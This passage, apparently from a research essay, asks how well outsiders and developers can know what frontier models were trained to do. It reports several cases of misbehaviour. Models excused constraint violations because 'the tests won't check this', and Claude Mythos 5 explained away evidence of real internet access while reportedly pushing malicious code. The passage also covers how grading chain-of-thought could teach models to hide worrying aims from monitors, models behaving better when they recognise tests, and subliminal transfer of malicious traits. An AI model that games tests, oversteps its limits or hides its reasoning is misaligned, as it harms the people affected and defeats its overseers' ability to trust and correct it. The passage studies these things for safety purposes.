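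*Membership tests* try to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it uses, so most tests treat an unusually low loss as evidence that a text was included. But a text can also have a low loss because it is simple or resembles many others. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several such tests on models whose training data is public and found that most barely did better than guessing. When a model is trained on a large corpus with few passes over the data, each text has little effect on it. Some earlier successes came from comparing older training texts with newer texts that were not used in training, so the tests may have detected the date rather than membership.

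Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried a test that needs much more computation in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many reference models on different subsets of a corpus, then compared how a text scored under models trained on it and under models that were not. The test worked, but in realistic settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5.

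Errors of that size are a serious problem when most candidates were not in the corpus. Suppose that a test flags 65% of the texts used in training and 35% of those that were not, and that 10% of the candidates were used. (These figures are also invented.) The share of flagged texts that were really in the training data is

$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.1}{0.65 \times 0.1 + 0.35 \times 0.9} \approx 0.17$$

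so five out of six accusations would be wrong. The test is better at estimating a total. If the two error rates are known, the flagged share of a large collection is $0.35 + 0.30m$, where $m$ is the share used in training, and an outsider can solve for $m$. But measuring the error rates requires texts of the same kind whose status is known, and a developer that keeps its corpus secret does not supply them.

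Outsiders can learn something about training data from these methods, which work best on coarse facts about pretraining. For example, they could show that a model was trained on a lot of code, which may be enough to explain why it writes good Python. If a model flatters users because of the weight given to one reward signal among several, these methods could not reveal that.

### Data written by other models

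Synthetic data would make the training objective harder to know even if developers published every file. When a student model trains on a teacher model's answers, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, but the teacher determines which probabilities minimise it.

The model in the earlier reward-model example gave the agreeable answer 98% of the time. A student trained to copy it would score best on its own objective by also giving that answer 98% of the time, although its own training used no judge or reward. If the developer first filtered out nine in ten of the agreeable answers, the odds of an agreeable answer would fall from 49 to 1 to 4.9 to 1, and the student would still score best by giving it 83% of the time. The formula for the student's objective is simple and fully known, but the probabilities it fits come from the teacher's reward.

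These chains of models can involve more than one company. Anyone can read the fine-tuning answers that DeepSeek R1 wrote for Olmo 3, but explaining why R1 gave those answers depends on data that only DeepSeek has.

Training data can teach a model a preference that a careful reader would not find in the data, unlike agreeable answers, which can be counted. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed every output that was not a plain list of numbers in the required format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction did not have this effect.

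Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10% of a set of ordinary questions, while the control models did so less than 1% of the time. Language models that were shown the data could not reliably identify the teacher's trait, which suggests that the signal was not a hidden meaning in the numbers.

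The trait generally did not pass between different kinds of model. For example, numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano had little effect on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student need to start from the same or very similar weights.

A model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows why this matters. Its preference for owls is $u+v$, its answer to a number task is $u$, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both weights equally, say to 0.5, so its preference for owls becomes 1 and its answer becomes 0.5. Training a student with the same starting weights only to copy that answer raises its $u$ to 0.5, which also raises its preference for owls to 0.5. In a student whose preference for owls is $v-u$ instead, the same training lowers that preference to −0.5.

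Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for small training steps. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $L_T$ the loss on which the teacher trained. One small step takes the teacher to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon d$, where $d = -\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. The student then takes a step with learning rate $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's on some input $x$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$, the student's weights change by approximately

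$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\varepsilon\, J^{\top}J\,d$$

and the teacher's original loss, evaluated for the student, changes by approximately

$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J d\rVert^2 \le 0$$

The result can't be positive for any $x$. Copying the teacher on numbers, or on anything else, therefore moves the student towards the teacher's objective or leaves it where it was. The argument assumes the same $\theta_0$ for both models. Without this assumption, the result could be positive or negative. The argument covers only tiny steps and a simple loss, so it helps explain the owl result but does not predict how strong the effect will be in ordinary training.

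It is hard to know how often the condition holds in frontier training. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. This makes this kind of transfer from GPT-5.6 less likely but still possible, because separately trained models could start from the same initial weights. Developers can also generate data with earlier checkpoints of the model they are training, which share its initial weights. The unreleased models that helped write the data for Claude Opus 5 might include such checkpoints or be unrelated to it. Anthropic does not identify them, and providers are asked in the template to name a general-purpose model only if it is on the market.

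To find out how training on a set of numbers changes a model, someone would need the model's starting checkpoint as well as the numbers. They could then train a copy and question it, and would discover its preference for owls if they thought to ask about animals.

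## What developers know about their own training

A developer could answer many of the public's questions about training by publishing its files. Others would remain open even then, such as which behaviors a model will learn from training on a list of numbers.

Disclosure can help outsiders learn a frontier model's objective only if developers, who have full access, can determine it themselves. The best evidence so far of how much developers can learn from that access comes from investigations that OpenAI and Anthropic each published in 2026 of their own training.

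### A taste for goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem especially alarming, and OpenAI looked into it again only when GPT-5.4 used the words much more often.

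The second analysis found that the goblins clustered. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per answer, mentions were therefore far more frequent in Nerdy answers than in the rest, by a factor of

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78$$

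An instruction to be playful might make the model mention goblins even without training, so this ratio does not show that training was responsible. OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the creature words. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in them. OpenAI writes that it had "unknowingly" given high rewards for metaphors with creatures. It does not say how much higher the scores were, but under a method such as the group-mean rule, even a small, consistent difference between answers to the same prompt pushes the model in one direction.

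The training code applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. A toy model with two parameters shows how a reward can spread like this. Let the log-odds that an answer mentions a goblin be $a$ without the Nerdy instructions and $a+b$ with them. A reward that applies only under the instructions raises $a+b$, and gradient descent does this by raising $a$ and $b$ by the same amount $\delta$. For a rare word, this multiplies the frequency by about $e^{2\delta}$ in Nerdy answers and by about $e^{\delta}$ in all others. If goblins became four times as common in Nerdy answers, they would become twice as common elsewhere. OpenAI saw almost equal increases, which in this toy model would mean that nearly all the change went into $a$, the parameter that the two conditions share. An engineer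 could not have learned from the reward code alone where the habit would appear.

OpenAI also proposes that the habit passed from one model to the next through training data. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model wrote more of them. Developers then reused such answers as fine-tuning data, which made the habit stronger. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, as one would expect if the data had passed on the habit. The search established only that the words were in the data. OpenAI reports no training run that left them out, so nobody can say how much of the habit came from them.

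This case is fairly good evidence that developers can know their objective. The reward signal had a name and a stated purpose, and OpenAI had kept the answers that the signal scored. Once somebody searched for "goblin", OpenAI could trace the cause. But nobody testing a reward for nerdiness would have thought to count that word, and the first clue came from users' complaints about something else, an overfamiliar tone. That tone would have been much harder to trace this way, because a single rare word is about the easiest habit to count.

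OpenAI also found the cause late, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. It withdrew the personality in March 2026, and removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed the mentions of goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to reduce them.

### Graders that saw the reasoning

The written reasoning that a model produces before its answer is called its *chain of thought*. Developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, which works only if the model has no incentive to make the reasoning look good. Both companies therefore intend the reward to be $r(x,y)$, which depends on the task $x$ and the answer $y$ but not on the chain of thought $c$. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had still not trained on the chain of thought.

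In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, so the reward in those episodes could depend on $c$. The error occurred only in tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, in office tasks and in a small set of science and engineering environments. In some cases, a preference model also received the reasoning. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much this changed the way Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it is plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason without writing its thoughts down, or to keep secrets.

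The report also mentions a deliberate exception. Anthropic filtered some fine-tuning data, taken from the transcripts of earlier models, with tools that could read the reasoning. This filter does not appear in the cross-entropy formula for that stage, but it affected which reasoning the model learned to imitate.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists two earlier cases in which training was exposed to a model's chain of thought (CoT). A separate error in the training of Opus 4.6 affected far fewer episodes, most of them near the end of training. The Opus 4 exposure seems to have happened because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid training on the reasoning at all. If the company had not decided what it intended to reward, one can't say that the code departed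 from the intended reward.

Redwood argues that someone who inspected 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the 8% error. The arithmetic supports this. If a share $s$ of the episodes is faulty, the probability that $n$ random episodes include no faulty one is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-s)^n$$

With $s = 0.08$ and $n = 100$, this is about 0.0002, or one chance in 4,000. Redwood puts the smaller error in Opus 4.6 at less than 0.01% of samples. At that rate, 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 samples.

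Redwood points out that sampling also works only if the inspector knows that the grader's input should not include reasoning. It also suggests an automated test, in which a program alters only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood thinks that noticing the error should have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing such errors would take a couple of person-weeks. It admits that it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic, so these estimates deserve less weight than the arithmetic.

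OpenAI built an automatic detector, which found the same kind of error in past training runs. According to SDPnoticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*, a Spanish-language news report, the detector looks for text from the chain of thought in the inputs to the reward. It found such text in the inputs to a reward for useful work, a penalty for needless requests for confirmation, and a penalty for following instructions that an attacker had planted. The errors affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, several smaller models and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. SDPnoticias puts the share of affected samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking at less than 0.6%, while Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which examines OpenAI's own report, puts it at 1.5%. Both figures are much smaller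 than Anthropic's.

OpenAI concluded that the errors were unlikely to have had a substantial effect. According to the review, graders with access to the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders without it, and a measure of how well monitors can use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the measure did not change. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the larger reasoning model, although a rerun is the best available test and that model's reasoning matters most.

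Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI but shows how an effect could have escaped both checks. If the model mentioned a worrying aim in one of every thousand affected episodes, and the grader lowered the reward only in those, training could teach the model to stop mentioning the aim while barely changing the graders' overall agreement or the monitoring measure. Redwood puts the probability that the errors suppressed evidence of this kind at about 3%.

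Whether such weak pressure could matter depends partly on how much reinforcement learning the models went through, which OpenAI knows but treats as commercially sensitive. It also depends on how quickly a model drops a rare kind of remark under weak pressure, which nobody knows. OpenAI's experiments measured how various amounts of pressure affected other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounds, so publishing the amount of reinforcement learning would not settle the question.

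The errors had produced no strange behaviour that anyone traced back to them, so OpenAI could find them only by checking what the graders received. It could do this automatically because a program can test the rule that graders must not see the reasoning, whereas no one would have thought to write a rule against favouring goblins. In September 2026, OpenAI included the rule about graders in its proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, along with a review of training datasets by AI agents and people, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

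Checks for less specific faults are less reliable. Before training, Anthropic examines its environments for ways to cheat and for rewards that do not match the prompt. This process has caught many problems but missed some faulty environments, and Anthropic has not measured how well it works. Anthropic also monitors for cheating during training. In a test with realistic examples of cheating, the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe. It did not reliably detect when a model did only the part of a task that would be graded, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. The test also covered only kinds of cheating that Anthropic already knew about.

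### A habit without a definite cause

In the goblin case, OpenAI traced a behaviour to the reward behind it. Anthropic tried to do the same for a more serious behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 but did not succeed. In a security test, the model had explained away strong evidence that it was connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls this *biased reasoning*, or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what one is doing.

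Before looking for the cause, the team needed to measure the habit. It built 12 simulated scenarios designed to elicit biased reasoning and ran each one five times per checkpoint, for 60 runs per checkpoint. Another language model scored each run from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A run could score badly if, for example, the model argued that publishing a package to a software registry did not count as attacking the registry.

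Scores have generally improved from one generation to the next. Models from Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 to Opus 4.8 had means between about 4.5 and 5.9, and the newest ones had means below 2. But Mythos 5 scored worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. It also scored slightly better than the older models, although Anthropic considers its behaviour in the security test more severe than anything the company had reported before. The average score does not capture what made that behaviour so severe.

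The team then used language models to search reinforcement learning records for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, gave a reason to ignore it and then violated it. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the reason was some version of "the tests won't check this". In a narrower search, limited to certain computer and website tasks, the team looked for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused on the grounds that its environment was simulated.

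| Model | Mean score in the 12 scenarios | Flagged episodes, early in training | Flagged episodes, late in training | Excused as simulated, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 2.4 | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.081% |
| Mythos 5 | 4.0 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 0.14% |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.21% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.022% |

Late in training, Opus 5 showed more of both behaviours than Mythos 5, but it did far better in the scenarios. Someone who saw only the late-training figures would have judged Opus 5 the more worrying model. The early figures fit the scenario results a little better, since Mythos 5 excused such acts as simulated in 0.65% of episodes at that stage. Anthropic warns that comparisons between its models are hard to interpret because the models trained on different mixtures of environments.

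Because the rates did not rise during training, Anthropic thinks that its environments do not directly reward biased reasoning. This is reasonable evidence, but a steady overall rate could also result from opposite trends in different environments. To use invented figures, if half the environments reward excuses and raise their frequency from 2% to 4%, while the other half penalise them and lower it from 4% to 2%, the overall rate stays at 3%. The model could still carry the habit it learned in the first half into similar situations.

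The search did find a possible source of the model's belief that its surroundings were simulated. Some computer tasks had flaws that made the intended solution impossible, and models working on them guessed passwords or invented data. They sometimes gave the excuse that the website was a mock-up, which was true in training. Most training environments are simulations or have no connection to the real world, so Anthropic suggests that its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That assumption would usually be right during training but could be badly wrong outside it. The suggestion is plausible, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than the other models, since they all trained in simulations.

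One experiment came closer to isolating a cause. The team took a checkpoint from midway through the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of *alignment environments*. In a typical one, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. The checkpoint had a mean score of 5.2. The finished Mythos 5, which was trained without these environments, scored 4.1, and the version trained with them scored 2.8. This is good evidence that the added environments reduce biased reasoning. It is not evidence of where the habit came from, because training can suppress a habit without being related to its cause.

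Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early alignment environments and another without them but with a new penalty for unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and later called the removal of the environments a mistake "stemming from imperfect information". Like Ai2's informal tests of Olmo, the employees' opinions helped to select the finished model and so are part of its effective objective. Because the versions differed in two ways, even Anthropic could not tell which change accounted for the results.

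XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise when they are being tested. The scenarios were simulations, so a model that notices this might behave well in them and differently elsewhere. Anthropic admits similar doubts about a separate simulated test of its newer models. If the Institute's suspicion is right, part of the improvement that Anthropic attributes to training is an effect of the testing.

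Anthropic ended up with a partial remedy and several possible contributing causes, but no definitive root cause. Secrecy can't explain this, because its researchers had access to the training data, the intermediate checkpoints and the environments, and could continue training from a checkpoint of their choice.

### How much access settles

Someone who holds that the objective is known can still find some support in these investigations. OpenAI traced the goblins to a particular reward, and both companies identified the graders that had seen the reasoning. In each case the information already existed, and better record-keeping could have revealed it sooner. On this view, developers have been careless about something they can know, and more inspectors would fix the problem.

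That argument is persuasive for the reward the code computed. Developers can log every score, sample what the graders receive and test each written rule, so they could get close to a complete record. The argument is weaker for what the rewards selected for. Even after identifying the faulty graders, OpenAI could say only that they were unlikely to have changed its models much, and Anthropic could say less. To learn more, developers have to train and compare more models, which is expensive and lets them answer only one question at a time.

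Two of the three faults were traced, but that fraction shouldn't be treated as a success rate either, because companies can publish only the faults they find. These three came to light because users complained, a company checked a rule it already had, or a model did serious damage. A fault not exposed in one of these ways would be missing from the list. In all three cases, the developer had trained or released models before it understood the problem, and by its own account it had expected the training to have a different result.

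The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, with access to checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes to the training. One claim they will assess is that training did not give the models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, so the public may get a conclusion without all the reasons for it. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess.

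## Whether the pretraining objective still explains the finished model

Anthropic's unsolved case, the biased reasoning of Mythos 5, concerned reinforcement learning, which comes late in training. Someone who thinks the objective is known can accept that the late stages are unclear but argue that they hardly matter, because the form of the next-token loss is public, pretraining takes up most of the training, and most of what a model does supposedly comes from pretraining. Olmo 3, for example, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, while its reinforcement learning used only about 105,000 prompts. If this argument is right, a scientist can ignore the later stages and still explain most of the finished model's behaviour.

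How well this holds up depends on the behaviour in question. The reply does best with the mistakes that models make.

### Errors

Ku and colleagues expected a model to do better when the right answer is a common string of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had already tested this in *Embers of Autoregression*, which is probably the best example of successfully explaining language models by their training objective. (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.) They asked what tendencies to expect in a system shaped by predicting internet text, then looked for those tendencies in tasks that seem unrelated to prediction.

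Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. The probability of an output, given an input, satisfies

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output})$$

In a task with one correct answer, such as decoding a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, and the second factor should then make no difference. But a trained network rarely estimates the first factor perfectly. Some wrong answers keep a positive value, and the commoner ones among them gain an advantage. Suppose that a model's grasp of the cipher favours the right word over a similar wrong one by 9 to 1. If both words are equally common, it gives the right one a probability of 90%. If the wrong word is 20 times as common, the odds become 9 to 20, and the probability of the right word falls to 31%. (The figures are invented.)

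McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and made a third by shuffling the words of the second. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" in the second set. The same rule decodes all three sets, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and only 13% of the shuffled ones. In many of its mistakes, it replaced unlikely text with more likely text, as when it changed the odd name "Annathon" to "Annabeth".

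They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences when each letter was shifted by 1 place in the alphabet and 76% when the shift was 3, which Julius Caesar used, but 2% when it was 2. It sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention far less often. For numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending. This makes it less likely that models simply find anything "reversed" harder.

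The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found that performance depended on the probabilities. The five models came from four companies, each with its own post-training, so a weakness found in all five is more likely to come from something they have in common. Next-token prediction on internet text is the obvious candidate.

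OpenAI has not published GPT-4's corpus, so for this explanation McCoy and colleagues had to count how often each cipher shift appears in C4, a public collection of web text. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3, which is the explanation's one clear failure. They suggest that GPT-4's corpus may contain a different mixture of documents, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

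McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning for later work. They conjectured that next-word prediction shapes a model more than instruction tuning does because that phase of training is much longer. This is nearly the same as the reply under discussion. The conjecture would be harder to defend for a model with a great deal of later training.

### What reinforcement learning did to the errors

OpenAI's o1, first released as a preview in September 2024, was such a model. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, large-scale reinforcement learning taught it to use its chain of thought productively, and its performance kept improving with more of this training. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the earlier tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

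The probability of the answer still affected o1's accuracy. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Both figures were much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. On all four tasks used for this comparison, o1 also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

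A task's frequency affected o1 much less than GPT-4. GPT-4 had formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words and 3% from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tests had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list better in alphabetical than in reverse order. It also decoded text shifted by 13 letters better than text shifted by 12, but only when the answer was not a very probable sentence. Although o1 formed second-letter acronyms almost perfectly, it used far more tokens on them than on first-letter ones.

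Someone who considered only pretraining would have wrongly expected the acronym gap to persist, but considering only the later training, which rewards correct reasoning, would not have led them to expect the cipher result. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a complete analysis must consider every kind of optimisation applied to a system. They leave open where in o1 the remaining effect arises. It could come from generating any text at all, or from a preference for lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-looking answers.

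Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on some of that year's reasoning models in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They took 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one slightly to make the answer obvious. One puzzle is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. In the edited version there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and turn maroon.

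| Model | Famous puzzles solved | Trivial versions solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without extended reasoning) | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

Every model did worse on the easier questions, often because it repeated parts of the solution to the famous one. For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote a trivial version with a new setting, such as football fans instead of chameleons. All models did better on these than on the trivial versions with the familiar wording. GPT-4o improved from 33% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%. But o3 solved 75% of the trivial versions in this subset and 73% of the originals, so its drop had disappeared.

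Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found much the same with 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. Eleven models solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the variations, often giving the memorised solution instead. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a smaller case in which DeepSeek R1 had to encode text with a shift cipher, producing a meaningless and extremely improbable string like "udnler coptzh". It got the final string wrong in all five attempts, though its intermediate reasoning was sometimes correct.

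These results fit the prediction from the next-token loss, but they are weaker evidence for it than the cipher tests. Famous puzzles may well appear in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data too, and a model could have learned the stock solution there. For closed models, no outsider can tell which stage is responsible. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these tests on the frontier models of 2026, which probably make far fewer such mistakes. If so, the pretraining objective would explain less of what users see than it once did. That would not refute McCoy and colleagues, who claim only that some cases are harder than others, because a test on which a model makes no mistakes can't show which cases are harder for it.

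### Abilities

The second argument for ignoring the later stages is about what models can do. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, under which a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

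The hypothesis predates reasoning models, but a version of it has survived them. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Instead of asking how often a model gets a problem right, they asked whether it gets the problem right at least once in $k$ attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

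$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Allowing more attempts can reverse which model ranks higher. In an invented example, a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2% before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the earlier model almost certainly solves A and has a 99.4% chance of solving B, while the later model solves only A. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several model families. They concluded that the base model could already produce all the trained model's reasoning paths, and that training had made good paths more frequent but had eliminated some others.

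Other findings support the idea that reinforcement learning draws on abilities the model already has. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it changes the model's choices mostly at a few critical points, often at words such as "But" or "Wait" where the reasoning changes direction. Some models even improve at mathematics when the rewards have nothing to do with whether the answer is correct. Such rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the ability must come from earlier training. One explanation is that the test questions had leaked into the pretraining data of the Qwen models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) disputes this because meaningless rewards also helped without any leak, provided that the model was already good at the task.

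The most direct quantitative support comes from chess. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes language models with 5 million to 1 billion weights, trained in a small-scale version of the usual sequence: pretraining on human games, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted final performance well, and models that had seen more games in pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning. This is a quantitative explanation in terms of the pretraining objective, but it covers only one game and fairly small models, and it requires knowing the amount of reinforcement learning.

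Several replies dispute that later training only selects among abilities the pretrained model already has. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that most experiments had stopped too early. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and repeatedly reset the reference model for the KL penalty so that the model could keep changing. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems a model can barely solve, or cannot solve in many samples, and provides guidance from a teacher on them. It then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

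The curriculum result does not quite contradict Yue and colleagues, because the new reasoning came from the teacher, not the reward. But this gives little support to the view that the pretraining objective explains the finished model, because it means abilities can enter after pretraining from a source that the next-token loss on internet text does not describe.

Part of the disagreement is over what "already present" means. A language model gives every text some positive probability, so in a formal sense every solution is present before the later stages of training, and the exponential formula for combining stages can only reweight it. In practice, an ability that would take a million attempts to appear is absent. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^{10}$,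 or about 6 in a million, and has a 0.15% chance of succeeding even once in 256 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but a user would reasonably say that the trained model had learned to do something new.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) covers experiments that support the same conclusion. In artificial reasoning tasks, models that were first fine-tuned on the separate skills generalised to new kinds of problem after reinforcement learning, while models fine-tuned on complete solutions did not. What reinforcement learning could achieve therefore depended on how the intermediate fine-tuning stage had taught the skills.

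Selection alone can also make a large difference. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) considers training texts that mix short answers with long, worked-out ones. One of its tasks is to say whether the number of ones in a string of 50 bits is odd or even. Suppose, with invented proportions, that one text in ten works through the bits and the rest jump to the answer, and that a model can do the task only by working through it. The next-token loss teaches the model to copy this mixture, so it works through the bits 10% of the time, guesses otherwise, and is right 55% of the time. Suppose it then answers many questions and is retrained on only its correct answers. This keeps all of the long answers but only half of the guesses, so the odds of a long answer double with each round, from 1 to 9 at the start to 128 to 9 after seven rounds. The model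 is then right 97% of the time, although it has learned no new method and someone who knew the pretraining objective and the full corpus would have predicted 55%.

Pretraining predicts fairly well which abilities a little further training can bring out, and roughly how much a given amount of further training will achieve, but not which of those abilities will be reliable in the finished model.

### Dispositions

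The reply is weakest when applied to dispositions, meaning what a model tends to do when it is able to do several things, such as flatter or criticise, refuse or comply. Internet text includes writing by flatterers and blunt critics, and a model with a low loss has to be able to continue both kinds. How it will behave as an assistant depends on which kind the later stages favour.

The *LIMA* result suggests that a small amount of later training can change a model's behavior substantially, although the paper used it to play down the importance of such training. If 1,000 examples are enough to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, 1,000 different examples might turn it into something else. The less data this takes, the more a model's behavior depends on small datasets that nobody outside the company has seen.

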